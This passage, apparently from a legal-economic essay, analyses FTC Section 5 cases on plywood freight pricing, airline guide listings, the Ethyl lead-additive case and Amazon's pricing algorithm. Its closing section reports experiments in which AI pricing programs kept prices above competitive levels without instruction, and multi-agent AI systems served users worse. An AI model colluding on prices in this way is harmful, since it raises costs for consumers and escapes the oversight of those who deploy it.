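The FTC had some evidence that the freight charge affected prices. Internal memos described freight pick-up as a source of income. Southern producers preferred to ship east, where the higher freight from Oregon increased the pick-up. Invoices showed the same price for deliveries at different distances within one freight zone. The companies used West Coast freight even in transfers between their own divisions. They calculated freight at rail rates although most southern plywood travelled by truck, and buyers could not get a true price at the mill gate. The commissioners concluded from this evidence that the freight charge was more than a formality, and that it narrowed the range of prices and held them above the competitive level.

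The judges said the FTC had offered "little more than a theory of the likely effect". To overturn the agency's finding under the substantial-evidence standard, they had to explain why it was unreasonable.

The judges' main reason was that prices did not match. The administrative law judge had found no proof that the practices led to exactly matching offers to any customer. Buyers telephoned around for the best price, and over the long run prices moved with housing starts, weather, strikes and boxcar shortages. Under Pittsburgh plus, the steel makers had shared both the base price and the freight, but the plywood makers shared only the freight, and the index price was open to bargaining. The FTC had also weakened its case by telling an appeals court, in the chain makers' case, that if sellers competed on base prices, there could be no "systematic matching" of delivered prices.

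The FTC answered that the formula had at least narrowed the range of prices. But all the mills also took their index prices from the same trade reports, Crow's and Random Lengths, which the agency had not challenged. It had no evidence of how much of the narrowing came from the freight part of the formula, and standard goods tend to sell at similar prices anyway. The judges accepted that prices can vary even when all of them are too high, but said this possibility was not evidence that plywood prices were too high. They seem right on the record they had, though the same reasoning would protect a group of sellers who overcharge everyone by slightly different amounts.

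No expert testified in support of the FTC's theory, even though the agency's argument was almost entirely economic and it had described the case as "close and unusual". The companies' economist, Dr. Steiner, testified that changing the form of the quotation would not make a seller accept less. The point about raising the index price came from his testimony, and the FTC cited no evidence against it.

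No buyer complained, either. Buyers said that the formula had no effect on price, and many preferred it because it made western and southern plywood easy to compare. (The FTC thought this discouraged bargaining.) The lack of complaints seems the weakest of the court's reasons. Most of these buyers were middlemen, who lose little from an overcharge that all their competitors also pay and that they can pass on to builders. The judges noted this problem but still counted the lack of complaints against the FTC.

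The profit figures also gave the FTC little support. Southern mills had earned more than western ones, but they had a real advantage in shipping costs, and the profits had been drawing in new mills until very recently. The companies pointed out that Georgia-Pacific earned about the same in both regions from 1973 to 1975. The commissioners had admitted that the data were poor and that they had placed "little reliance" on them.

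The commissioners reasoned that a uniform artificial charge was bound to raise prices, and they put the burden on the companies to show that bargaining regularly cancelled the effect. When the companies failed to show this, the commissioners found a violation. The judges said that this forced the companies to prove a negative. Only the effect on prices separated an unlawful formula from a lawful one, so presuming that effect would have decided the case.

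### Prices without the formula

The FTC argued in its defence that nobody could know what plywood would have cost without West Coast freight. The judges wrote that they were "sympathetic with the difficulties of proof" but could not condemn a practice that companies had adopted without agreement unless there was "some reliable indicator" of its effect on overall prices. The FTC might have supplied such an indicator without fully reconstructing what prices would have been.

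Plywood buyers had already done so in a private suit against Georgia-Pacific, Weyerhaeuser and Willamette, three of the same five companies. In November 1978 a federal jury in Louisiana found that the three had conspired with all the other southern plywood makers from 1968 to 1973, and that the buyers' loss was the full amount of the phantom freight. The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in *In re Plywood Antitrust Litigation* (1981). The buyers had found a 1972 Weyerhaeuser memo whose author reported a friendly visit to Georgia-Pacific and wrote that the two companies could now "keep in touch without exposing our individual companies to any risks". The buyers' economist testified that competition would have removed the phantom freight, and the jury accepted this over the contrary testimony of the companies' economist.

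The buyers' economist had no more direct knowledge of the missing prices than the FTC did. But the buyers had proved a conspiracy that cost them money, so the law allowed the jury to estimate the amount by "just and reasonable inference". The FTC had not proved an agreement, so it had to show the effect directly. Still, testimony like the economist's would have given the commissioners conflicting evidence to weigh, and an appeals court should be slow to overturn their choice between two experts.

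On May 17, 1982, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the companies' appeal in *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Lyman Lamb Co.* *Plywood Antitrust Litigation*, a summary by Farella Braun + Martel, one of the buyers' law firms, values the verdict at about $2 billion and reports that the case settled for $168 million before the Court ruled.

Economists have since worked on the question that the FTC thought unanswerable, and some of their work supports the judges' caution. *Basing Point Pricing* (Thisse and Vives, 1992) shows that unrestricted price competition in a single round does not generally produce basing-point pricing, but that the pattern can emerge when rivals interact over time. In one of the paper's models, each firm chooses a pricing policy before competing for customers. One equilibrium is for each firm to charge its mill price plus actual freight near home and to match its rival's delivered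 price elsewhere when that is profitable. The pattern alone therefore does not show whether firms colluded or acted independently.

Other papers study plywood itself. *The Conventional Wisdom about Cross-Haul* argues that a monopoly model with a basing point readily explains the conduct in the buyers' case, while explanations that assume competitive sellers have to rely on outside factors. *Imperfect Competition and Basing-Point Pricing* (Gilligan 1993) describes how the overcharge could arise if competition is strong at the basing point and weaker elsewhere. In the Georgia example, competition among western mills brings the price down to $200 plus $40. A southern mill with little local competition can then charge just under $240, and its markup equals its phantom freight. The $28 is then a real overcharge, caused by weak competition among southern mills. A ban on the formula would not by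 itself strengthen that competition, so the mills might well raise the index price, as the judges expected.

The most direct test is *Imperfect Competition and Basing-Point Pricing* (Gilligan, 1992), which used the FTC's move against the practice in the mid-1970s as a natural experiment. The delivered price of fir plywood, for which buyers had been paying actual freight from the West, did not change, while the delivered price of southern pine plywood fell for many buyers. If the mills had simply raised the index price to make up for the lost freight charges, pine prices would have stayed the same. The steady price of fir also makes it less likely that a general slump in demand explains the fall.

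This is good evidence that the judges' common-sense prediction was wrong for many buyers, but weaker evidence for the FTC's legal theory. The jury had found a conspiracy that lasted until the end of 1973, and the private suits were putting pressure on the same companies in the same years. Pine prices may have fallen because an agreement broke down, in which case the fall does not show what effect the formula would have had if it were used by mills that had never agreed on anything.

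Later methods could narrow that gap. *Tracing the Base* sets out a test to tell collusive from competitive pricing. The test uses sellers' transactions to work out which basing points they must have used, then compares these with the places where the goods were made. Pricing software may be easier to test than plywood mills, since researchers can run the same program with and without a given feature and compare the prices.

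## Harm without a competitive purpose: Official Airline Guides v. FTC (1980)

The FTC lost the plywood case because it had not shown that the freight formula raised prices. In *Official Airline Guides, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, also decided in 1980, the Second Circuit agreed with the FTC on the facts but still ruled against it. A publisher had harmed competition among airlines with no good reason and nothing to gain, and the court held that Section 5 did not give the FTC the power to stop it.

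### The missing connections

The Official Airline Guide appeared twice a month and listed the schedules and fares of flights in North America. The Reuben H. Donnelley Corporation published it until 1979, when Official Airline Guides, Inc. took over. From 1969 it was the only American publication that combined the schedules of all scheduled domestic airlines, and travel agents and ticket offices used it as their standard reference.

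Certificated carriers, the larger airlines, held a federal licence for their routes, while commuter airlines had no such licence and mostly flew small aircraft on short routes. Donnelley listed the direct flights of both groups, but it listed connecting flights, on which the passenger changes planes, only for the certificated carriers. Those carriers paid Donnelley hundreds of thousands of dollars for their listings in 1975 alone.

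The judges gave the example of a traveller going from Los Angeles to Rutland, Vermont, a trip with no direct flight. The connection listings might show a route through Boston, because certificated carriers flew both legs. Changing to a commuter flight in New York or Hartford might have been more convenient, but to discover that, the traveller had to think of an intermediate city and search the direct listings for two flights that fitted together.

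The FTC found that the omission handicapped commuter airlines wherever they competed with certificated carriers, which they did between about 432 pairs of cities in April 1975. Commuter airlines had been asking for the listings since 1969. Donnelley once raised the matter with the certificated carriers' trade association, but those airlines evidently did not want more competition, and the talks went no further.

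In April 1976 the FTC charged Donnelley with refusing to list commuter airlines' connecting flights, with keeping their direct flights in a separate list, and with conspiring to restrain trade. The administrative law judge upheld all three charges. The commissioners kept only the charge about connections. They thought Donnelley had an adequate business reason for the separate lists, and they found no proof of a conspiracy. Their order required Donnelley to list commuter connections under the same guidelines as other airlines' connections.

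### The findings the court upheld

Donnelley first argued that the FTC had no jurisdiction. Section 5 exempts air carriers, which another agency regulated at the time, and Donnelley said the exemption should also cover conduct that affected only competition among airlines. The court disagreed because the exemption depends on what kind of company the FTC is pursuing, and Donnelley was not an airline.

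Donnelley also said that the competition at stake was trivial, since commuter airlines carried about one million passengers in 1974 and certificated carriers about 190 million. The judges looked instead at the city pairs where the two groups competed. On 82 of them, commuter airlines carried 900,000 passengers that year and certificated carriers about four million, so the commuters had nearly a fifth of the traffic.

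Donnelley also pointed out that 70 percent of commuter passengers in 1971 were making connections, which suggested that travellers found the flights anyway. But that figure doesn't count travellers who never learned of a commuter connection. The FTC had testimony from people in the industry and statements from travel agents, and commuter traffic had risen after Donnelley began listing the connections. The FTC had no such before-and-after comparison in the plywood case.

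Donnelley had given the Commission no explanation for omitting commuter airlines' connecting flights. On appeal it said that these airlines were less reliable, but it had been willing to print their direct flights. When it later added the connections, the change cost $6,000 in total and caused no problems. The judges held that the FTC could properly call the refusal arbitrary.

Donnelley argued that this standard would expose a monopolist to a charge of monopolization if it acted in its own interest and a charge of arbitrariness if it did not. The judges were not persuaded, because Section 2 of the Sherman Act does not forbid every self-interested act by a monopolist. The Commission had also said that it would mainly consider a monopolist's economic interest when judging its reasons. The monopolist would have to consider competition among its customers only where there was "little justification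 for a business policy."

### The right to choose one's customers

The judges then asked whether Section 5 authorised the FTC to forbid the conduct it had proved. Donnelley relied on United States v. Colgate & Co. (1919), in which the Supreme Court said that a private business may use its "independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal". The Court limited this freedom to businesses with no purpose to create or maintain a monopoly, so whether a refusal to deal is lawful can depend on its purpose.

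The Commission had found no such purpose. It admitted that its decision might be partly inconsistent with Colgate but argued that the principle "must give way to a limited extent" when a monopolist uses its discretion arbitrarily.

In the precedents the FTC cited, the companies had a competitive stake in the refusal. A newspaper in Lorain, Ohio had turned away merchants who also advertised on a local radio station, to protect its own monopoly. The owners of a city's only railroad terminal had to admit other railroads on fair terms, but they were acting together, and the railroads they could shut out were their competitors. Donnelley had acted alone and did not run an airline. At oral argument the FTC's lawyers called the extension they wanted a "small step".

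The Second Circuit acknowledged that the FTC's view of what is unfair deserves great weight. It also found some justification for the FTC's argument that a monopolist's arbitrary refusal leaves the disadvantaged competitor with no recourse. But it thought that upholding the order would give the FTC "too much power to substitute its own business judgment" for the monopolist's in any decision that arguably affected competition in another industry. If the only supermarket in town stocked Birdseye vegetables but not Green Giant, the court wrote, the FTC could order it to stock Green Giant.

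The example leaves out part of the FTC's test, which also required the agency to find the supermarket's choice arbitrary. A shop with limited shelf space nearly always has a reason for what it stocks, but the FTC would have decided whether that reason was good enough, and this worried the court. The FTC had itself discussed a monopolist newspaper that rejects one cigarette company's advertisements because of its president's political views. It is hard to assess a refusal like that without ruling on matters far from economics.

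The opinion contains some tension. A few pages earlier, the judges had praised the Commission for distinguishing sensibly between separate lists, which it allowed, and a complete omission, which it did not. They objected to the Commission having such a power at all, not to how it had used its judgment in this case. They held that even a monopolist may choose its customers if it has no purpose to restrain competition or expand its monopoly and does not act coercively. They added that they were deciding this "absent enlightenment from above, or clarification from Congress".

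### The shrimp peelers

The FTC's best precedent was the Fifth Circuit's *Emile M. Lapeyre et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1966). The Lapeyre family held patents that gave it a monopoly on the machines used to peel shrimp for canning. It leased the machines through the Peelers Company and also owned Grand Caillou, a Gulf Coast cannery. From 1949, Gulf canners paid 55 cents per 100 cycles of the machine's roller. When canneries opened in the Pacific Northwest in 1956, Peelers charged them $1.10.

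The company said it charged in proportion to the labour saved. Peeling a shrimp by hand takes the same work whatever its size, and northwestern shrimp are so small that a pound contains at least twice as many as a pound of Gulf shrimp. Suppose 100 cycles peel ten pounds of shrimp on either coast, and hand peeling costs a fifth of a cent per shrimp.

| For ten pounds of raw shrimp | Gulf Coast | Northwest |
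|---|---|---|
| Number of shrimp | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cost of peeling by hand | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Rent for the machine | $0.55 | $1.10 |
| Rent per shrimp | 0.11 cents | 0.11 cents |
| Rent per pound | 5.5 cents | 11 cents |

The company charged everyone the same per shrimp, so whether it was discriminating depended on the unit of measurement. But a machine costs no more to run on small shrimp. At equal rents, the machine would have removed the Northwest's disadvantage, but the higher rent preserved it.

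According to the opinions in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1964), Edwin Kaakinen, the first northwestern customer, had lost about $14,000 on his cannery by early 1959. At the Gulf rate, he would have paid more than $53,000 less and made roughly $39,000. An Alaskan cannery shut down in June 1960, just after Peelers raised its rent by a third. Peelers blamed the northwesterners' inexperience. The Commission accepted that this was part of the cause, but compared the excuse to throwing a drowning man an anchor because he was going under anyway.

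The commissioners disagreed about motive. The majority found that the family was protecting its cannery from new competitors, and called the higher rent an "almost panicky" reaction. Commissioner Philip Elman thought the cannery was only an "incidental beneficiary", because the family earned more from machines than from canned shrimp and had never given Grand Caillou a discount over its Gulf rivals. He thought Peelers simply charged what customers would pay. He still found a violation, because he thought that a firm with monopoly power must treat its customers with some of the fairness expected of a public utility, and may not cripple a large part of an industry to collect a monopoly price.

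The Fifth Circuit upheld the order on the rents and said it "need not resolve these contrary findings as to motive". It took much of its reasoning from Elman, almost word for word. He had described the problem as one of "the duty, if any, of a lawful monopolist" to avoid inflicting competitive injury on a class of customers, and the court repeated the phrase without "if any".

### Harm, motive or agency power

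In its case against Donnelley, the Commission relied on Elman's reasoning from the shrimp case. The Second Circuit replied that the shrimp monopolist had also competed in the injured market, which "surely distinguishes" the cases. The cases do differ in this way, but the court did not explain why the difference should matter.

This distinction does not obviously concern harm. Kaakinen would have paid the same excess rent if the family had never owned a cannery, and commuter airlines would have lost the same passengers if Donnelley had owned an airline. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp makes a related point in *The FTC's Anticompetitive Pricing Case Against Intel* (2010). Critics say that using Section 5 to protect a second market protects competitors, not competition. He replies that such a market can become less competitive in ways that harm consumers, even if no one monopolizes it.

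Harm is arguably rarer when the monopolist has no stake in its customers' market, because a supplier usually sells more when its customers compete and so has little reason to keep hurting some of them. Donnelley offered to change its policy soon after the FTC began investigating, though it would not bind itself to do so. Even if such cases are rare, the airlines in this one were still harmed.

Motive is a better explanation, because a monopolist that competes in the injured market has something to gain from the injury, and because the Second Circuit's rule refers to purpose. But it fits the shrimp case only if most of the commissioners were right about the family's motive. If Elman was right, the family had no purpose to restrain competition, and the Second Circuit's rule would apparently have protected it. The Fifth Circuit had declined to decide between the two accounts, so the Second Circuit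 distinguished the case by a fact that had not affected the Fifth Circuit's decision.

The best explanation is concern about agency power, the one explanation for which the Second Circuit gave reasons. A rule limited to monopolists that compete in the injured market covers few firms, and those firms can tell that it applies to them. Under Elman's rule, the FTC could review any monopolist's choices among its customers. The limit leaves some harm without a remedy, and the judges accepted that.

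Supporters of a broad Section 5 can point out, as Hovenkamp does, that private parties cannot sue under it, so a ruling for the FTC need not lead to a wave of claims for triple damages. Two commissioners made the same argument in 2009, saying that fear of private suits had led courts to narrow antitrust law. The argument would not have helped the FTC against Donnelley, because the judges were worried about the agency, not private suits.

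### Losing on evidence and losing on authority

The shrimp case included both kinds of outcome. The FTC had also ordered the family to sell machines to American canners, because the family was selling them to foreign canners. The Fifth Circuit struck down that part of the order for lack of substantial evidence, agreeing with Elman that the record contained too little information about foreign canners' costs. The FTC could in principle have filled the gap with cost figures, just as an economist's testimony might have helped it in the plywood case.

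More evidence of harm would have made no difference in the case against Donnelley, because the judges had already accepted that the harm was real. Evidence that Donnelley left out the connections to please the certificated carriers might have helped, because the FTC could then have relied on an agreement. But the commissioners had already rejected the conspiracy charge, and a win on that charge would have rested on the traditional ground.

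Otherwise the FTC needed a new ruling or a new statute. It could not rely on the friendlier Fifth Circuit, because a company that does business nationwide would appeal to the Second. In a 1982 case involving General Motors, the Commission wrote in passing that the Second Circuit had been wrong. The Transportation Department later cited the shrimp and airline guide cases to support proposed rules for the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights. The FTC (2003) replied that since the Donnelley case it had not held a monopolist liable for harm in a neighbouring market where the monopolist did not operate, and that it "would not take such a position today".

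## A standard that firms can follow: the Ethyl case (1984)

The FTC lost the plywood case because it lacked proof and the airline guide case because it lacked authority. Its case against the makers of lead additives for gasoline failed on both grounds, although it had a much fuller record than in the plywood case. The appeals judges mainly objected that companies could not have known in advance which of their practices were unfair. Lawyers call the case Ethyl, after one of the two companies that appealed.

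### Four sellers of a dying product

Lead antiknock compounds stop gasoline from igniting too early in an engine's cylinders. Refiners began using them in the 1920s, and Ethyl Corporation was the only American maker until Du Pont entered the market in 1948. PPG followed in 1961 and Nalco in 1964. In 1974 Du Pont had 38.4 percent of the market, Ethyl 33.5, PPG 16.2 and Nalco 11.8.

Sales of the compounds then fell from more than a billion pounds in 1974 to about 400 million in 1980, and forecasters expected 90 million by 1990. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which the Environmental Protection Agency required in new American cars from 1975, and the agency also limited the lead in gasoline. Nobody was going to build a new plant in a shrinking market. Refiners had no cheaper way to raise octane, and the additive was a tiny part of the cost of a gallon, so they bought about the same amount whatever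 the price. A price cut could therefore win customers from a rival for a while without enlarging the market.

The FTC counted profits as high if they exceeded 150 percent of the average return in the chemical industry. Du Pont and Ethyl exceeded that level in every year from 1974 to 1979, and PPG and Nalco did in most years. An Ethyl executive called the business a "golden goose". List prices rose 24 times in that period, and 20 of those times all the companies moved to identical prices on the same day. When Texaco offered substantial extra business in 1975 in return for a volume discount, all four companies quoted their list prices. Ethyl did so even though it had calculated that a discount would be profitable.

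### Three ordinary practices

On May 30, 1979, the FTC issued a complaint against several facilitating practices, which are business practices that make it easier for rivals to keep their prices aligned. It alleged no agreement, express or tacit, and no improper purpose. The administrative law judge upheld the whole complaint in *Initial Decision* (Barnes, 1981). The Commission later condemned three of the practices but dropped the charge about press announcements of price rises, because the companies learned of each other's prices from customers anyway.

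All four companies quoted a delivered price, with freight included, that was the same for every refiner in the country. A company therefore had to match only one figure for each compound. Without that system, matching its rivals would have required it to estimate the freight from four to six rival plants to each of about 150 refiners.

Du Pont and Ethyl also usually gave a few more days' notice of price rises than the 30 their contracts required. For example, if Du Pont announced on May 1 that its price would rise on June 5, the other companies had until May 6 to announce the same rise for the same day. If they announced a smaller one, Du Pont could reduce its own to match before any refiner had paid the higher price. In March 1977 Du Pont and Ethyl announced different increases at the same time, and an Ethyl memo noted that "competition must reply by Friday". By that Friday, Du Pont had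 reduced its increase to Ethyl's.

The third practice was the most-favoured-customer clause, which lawyers call a "most favored nation" clause. The seller promises that no customer will pay more than any other. Suppose a company sells 100 units at $10 each, which cost it $6 each to supply, and a large refiner offers to buy 20 more at $9. Without the clause, the company earns an extra $60 from the order. With the clause, it must charge all its customers $9, and its profit falls from $400 to $360, so it refuses the discount. Du Pont and Ethyl each knew that the other used the clause, so each had reason to expect the other to refuse such discounts too.

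Ethyl adopted all three practices for innocent reasons, when it had no competitor to coordinate with. It began quoting delivered prices in 1937 because customers asked for them. It adopted the clause to assure small refiners that Standard Oil or Texaco would not get a better price, and it gave notice to help buyers plan their purchases.

### The Commission's test

The Commission ruled against the companies by three votes to one in March 1983. Michael Pertschuk, who had dissented when the agency gave up the cereal case, wrote for the majority. In *Opinion of the Commission*, he argued that a facilitating practice can violate Section 5 without any agreement, and explained how to identify such a case.

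The Commission would first ask whether the market's structure made coordination likely. The signs were few sellers, a standard product, barriers to entry, and buyers who would not buy much less if the price rose. The Commission would then ask whether the market had performed badly, for example through high profits, rigid market shares or rising prices despite idle plants. If so, it would look for evidence that the particular practice had substantially reduced competition, and then weigh any benefits to competition that might justify the practice. A company's purpose mattered mainly as evidence of the practice's effect.

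Pertschuk said that high parallel prices were not unlawful in themselves, because if they were, the Commission would have to decide what price was reasonable. Turner had raised the same objection earlier, but Pertschuk could also cite him in support. In their 1978 treatise, Areeda and Turner saw "no serious practical or logical problems" in ordering oligopolists to stop quoting only delivered prices.

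The order was correspondingly modest. It barred Du Pont and Ethyl from using the clauses and from announcing price rises earlier than their contracts required, and it made them offer refiners a price without freight. The Commission also found PPG and Nalco liable for their delivered prices but imposed no order on them. PPG was leaving the business, and Nalco had never led a price rise.

James Miller, the FTC's chairman, dissented. He was open to a rule against practices that a whole oligopoly used in lockstep for a long time, if they had no legitimate business reason and demonstrably reduced competition. But he thought the majority's standard was "too vague and unpredictable" for businesses to follow. He also thought it overlooked much of the competition in the industry. Du Pont and Ethyl gave refiners free equipment, safety advice, staff training and help with computer programs. Rivals found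 these services much harder to track than a list price, and Miller feared that the ruling would push companies toward the kind of competition that rivals could match most easily. Pertschuk replied that companies spend more on services precisely when they avoid competing on price.

### What the court required

Du Pont and Ethyl took their case to the Second Circuit, which had also decided the airline guide case. In *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C.* (1984), Judge Mansfield, writing for himself and Judge Kearse, accepted that Congress had deliberately left "unfair" undefined and that the FTC could act against conduct outside the other antitrust laws. But he wrote that Congress had authorised the FTC to ban only unfair practices, and that not every practice that reduces competition is unfair. The further the agency moved from collusion, coercion and predation, the more closely courts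 had to review its decisions.

The FTC therefore had a duty to define when a facilitating practice is unfair, so that businesses would have "an inkling as to what they can lawfully do". The judges found no such guidance in the Commission's decision. A company would have had to study the whole industry, including how each competitor would react to the others, which the judges thought "virtually impossible".

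They then set their own minimum standard. Without a tacit agreement, the FTC must show "at least some indicia of oppressiveness", such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent legitimate business reason. The FTC had conceded that the companies acted independently and that each practice had a legitimate purpose, so it could not meet this standard.

The FTC had also relied on the plywood decision. The judges found its conflicting passages "at best ambiguous" and gave it little weight.

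The court's second sign of oppressiveness, the lack of a business reason, is hard to reconcile with its own 1980 ruling. Donnelley had given the Commission no reason for leaving out the commuter airlines' connections, and the FTC still lost. The two decisions are consistent only if the lack of a business reason is necessary in some cases but not always sufficient. The judges' wording allows this, since they called their standard a minimum and said only that the FTC's argument "might have some merit" if the additive makers had been unable to give a reason. One could also distinguish the cases because Donnelley did not compete in the market it harmed, whereas Du Pont and Ethyl did.

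The judges compared their requirement to the plus factor in Sherman Act cases. The requirement left Section 5 with little role of its own in this area. If the FTC can show that rivals adopted the same practice to coordinate, or that none had its own reason for adopting it, the agency already has much of what it needs to prove an agreement under Section 1.

### Whether the practices raised prices

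All three judges also held that the FTC lacked substantial evidence that the practices had significantly reduced competition or that ending them would increase it. They relied heavily on evidence of discounting. Nalco sold more than 80 percent of its additive below list price, and PPG more than a third, rising to 58 percent in 1979.

| Company | Market share, 1974 | Most-favoured-customer clause | Sales below list price, 1974–1979 |
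|---|---|---|---|
| Du Pont | 38.4% | Standard | None |
| Ethyl | 33.5% | Standard | Almost none |
| PPG | 16.2% | Not in standard contract | About one-third |
| Nalco | 11.8% | In a minority of contracts | Over 80% |

The 80 percent figure is less impressive given Nalco's size. Its discounted sales made up about a tenth of the market, and PPG's about 6 percent, so about four-fifths of all the additive sold in these years went at list price. More than 80 percent of Nalco's business was with five large refiners that had promised to buy from it when it entered the market. Nalco had the highest costs of any producer, yet it beat the profit benchmark in most years while discounting most of its sales, which suggests that the list price was far above cost. The economists on both sides agreed that prices exceeded marginal cost, so the court's description of "a competitive market" is hard to accept.

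The FTC still had to show that the three practices had caused the high prices, and on this point the judges had a better argument. With two dominant sellers and buyers who would pay almost anything, prices would probably have stayed high without the practices. The companies' economists gave this explanation, and it fits the two-seller example in the first section, where the sellers match prices without any special device. Whenever one company changed its price, refiners telephoned the others looking for a better one, so rivals usually knew within hours. The court also noted that 20 of the 24 price rises followed announced increases in the price of raw lead, a cost that all the companies shared.

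The table seems to support the FTC on the clauses, since the two companies that used them as standard hardly ever discounted. Company documents also support it. In 1977 Ethyl's chairman asked about a possible "free-for-all" if Du Pont abandoned the clause, and according to an Ethyl planning paper, a contract without it would let the company meet competition selectively. But the companies' size could also explain why they rarely discounted. A small seller gains more from a price cut than a large one because it loses money on fewer existing customers. Nalco discounted freely even though some of its contracts contained the clause.

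The evidence on extra notice was weaker. The nearest thing to an experiment came in August 1977, when Du Pont, on its lawyers' advice, announced a price increase only 31 days ahead. Ethyl announced a smaller increase, and Du Pont reduced its own to match. Du Pont's marketing manager testified that the company then returned to longer notice. The Commission saw the episode as proof that the extra days mattered, while the judges cited it as an example of competition. The episode does not establish much either way. Short notice explains why Ethyl could not match Du Pont's date, but Ethyl could have announced the same price for a day or two later. Ethyl had also announced a smaller increase than Du Pont in March, when both companies gave extra notice.

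The judges' own historical comparison has similar weaknesses. They pointed out that from 1960 to 1974, when the same practices were in use, the price of one compound rose only 17 percent and the price of the other fell 10 percent, while prices in general rose 57 percent. But PPG and Nalco were entering a growing market for much of that time, and federal controls froze the price from August 1971 to January 1974. The Commission had claimed only that the practices did harm under certain conditions, and conditions before 1974 were quite different.

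The FTC had no expert witness in the plywood case, but in Ethyl the economist George Hay testified for the agency on how each practice could reduce price competition. His testimony would normally have helped the FTC on appeal. But even Judge Lumbard, who wrote separately and sympathised with the FTC's view of its powers, thought the record did not support a finding of substantial harm.

### Fair warning

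The judges' objection to the Commission's standard reflects an old legal principle that people should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act. The judges listed several features of the Commission's decision that no company could have predicted. The Commission had condemned a combination of practices that it did not consider unlawful separately. It had found the clauses unfair when Du Pont and Ethyl used them but not when Nalco did. It had allowed thirty days' notice but not a few days more, although nobody had proved that the extra days made any difference.

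The Commission had a reason for the last distinction. Refiners used the 30 days to order ahead at the old price, whereas the extra days mainly gave the sellers time to respond to each other. The judges replied that a company could withdraw or change its price rise at any time within the 30 days, whether or not it gave extra notice. Pertschuk had admitted that the companies might get around the ban by adjusting their dates, though he thought this would make matching more complicated. The distinction was therefore less arbitrary than the judges suggested, but it probably would not have achieved much.

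They also asked when the practices had become unlawful. It could have been when Ethyl adopted them as the only seller, when Du Pont arrived in 1948, or when PPG or Nalco followed. Pertschuk had already argued that a practice with a harmless origin can become harmful as an industry changes, and that the Commission should look at its present effect. This is sensible if the only consequence is an order to stop, but it is less satisfactory as guidance, because a company's conduct could become unlawful only because a competitor copied its contract.

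A lawyer for Du Pont in 1974 could have applied part of the Commission's test. Du Pont knew that it had three competitors, a standard product, and high profits. But the lawyer could not have known whether prices would have been lower without the clauses, since economists still disagreed about that after a long trial. The Commission required proof of effect to protect companies from excessive enforcement, but this was the part of the test that companies were least able to predict. The court's standard depends on a company's own purposes and reasons, which the company knows.

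The standard is clear but hard to meet, because almost every business practice has some legitimate reason behind it and the court did not provide for weighing a slight benefit against a serious harm. But it may have been easier to meet in this case than the result suggests. Du Pont's former marketing director testified that one purpose of the extra notice was to give "our competitors a chance to respond", though he also gave other reasons, including making sure that every customer got the news in time. Either an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate reason can meet the court's standard, so proof of an anticompetitive purpose should count even when the company also has a good reason. The FTC had never charged an improper purpose, which may explain why this testimony did not help it.

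### Judge Lumbard's separate opinion

Judge Lumbard agreed that the court should set the order aside, but only because the FTC had failed to prove harm. He would have left the scope of Section 5 to a later case in which the FTC had a stronger record and a better-defined standard.

He shared the majority's concern about vagueness but did not think it decisive. Judges already use balancing tests that are no more precise, including the rule of reason under the Sherman Act and the test for mergers under the Clayton Act. The list of plus factors from which courts infer an agreement is also broad and poorly defined. Like Averitt, he thought a somewhat vague standard was easier to accept under Section 5, because violations lead only to orders about future conduct.

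The last point is the strongest answer to the fair-warning objection. Du Pont and Ethyl would have paid nothing for the clauses they had already signed, and they would have learned from the order what they had to stop doing. Pertschuk had defended the Commission's approach on the same ground. The objection still has some force, though. Du Pont and Ethyl spent almost five years defending their practices, and a company that fears such long litigation may give up a useful practice that the FTC would never have challenged.

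Lumbard was also right that the court did not need to define unfairness to decide the case. The lack of proven harm was enough to defeat the order, and it was the only ground on which all three judges agreed. Given the FTC's concessions, the majority's standard would also have been enough, so a later court can reasonably treat it as a second basis for the decision. The remark about companies with no business reason was not a basis for the decision, because these companies had reasons. The judges therefore did not decide whether the FTC would win against a company that had none.

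### Later readings

The FTC eventually obtained a remedy in this market on traditional grounds. Octel, another maker of the additive, had arranged for Ethyl to close a plant and buy all its future supply from Octel. The FTC treated this as an anticompetitive agreement, and both companies settled.

Forty years after the Ethyl decision, a federal judge used its standard to let an FTC claim go forward. The FTC and a group of states had sued Amazon over, among other things, a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie. The *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Counts XIV, XV, and XIX* (2025) recounts the allegations that Amazon found many other online stores raised their prices when it did, and built the algorithm to predict when this would happen. The FTC brought this part of the case as a standalone Section 5 claim. Amazon (2024) argued that Congress had given the federal courts "no administrable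 standards" for such claims and that the FTC had to decide them first in its own proceedings.

Judge John Chun disagreed in the *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024). He wrote that courts had already laid out standards, and he applied the one from Ethyl, on which both sides relied. The Ethyl court had faulted the FTC for failing to define unfairness, but its decision provided the definition the agency needed. The judge did not rely on the broader policy the FTC adopted in 2022, because neither side had asked him to.

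Chun quoted both signs of oppressiveness but required only the first, an anticompetitive purpose. He found that purpose in the allegations that Amazon's early tests showed competitors matching its higher prices, and that Amazon then concentrated its price rises on products where it expected competitors to follow. On a motion to dismiss he had to assume these allegations were true, so he made no finding about what Amazon had done.

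*Much Ado About Nothing* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that Chun had chosen the right precedent but misapplied it. It also called tacit coordination with rivals an odd accusation to make against an alleged monopolist. Every price leader in an oligopoly expects its rivals to follow, or it would not raise its price. If that expectation is enough to prove an anticompetitive purpose, the Ethyl standard forbids much of the ordinary price leadership that the Ethyl judges meant to protect. The FTC can answer that Amazon did more than expect a response, because it allegedly built a tool to find the products whose prices it could safely raise.

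## Harm that no one designed: the evidence from AI systems

In the Amazon case, people allegedly built a tool to raise prices, so the judge could look for their purpose in the company's plans and tests. Software can also do harm that nobody planned. In experiments, pricing programs have kept prices high without being instructed to, and teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) have served patients and users worse than a single agent. Researchers can rerun such systems with one part changed, which the FTC could not do with the plywood industry.

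### What counts as emergent

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of an AI system, or of several interacting systems, that no developer or user designed or instructed. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) apply this idea to prices in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, using the term "algorithmic collusion" when learning programs produce prices above the competitive level "without human design to produce those outcomes".

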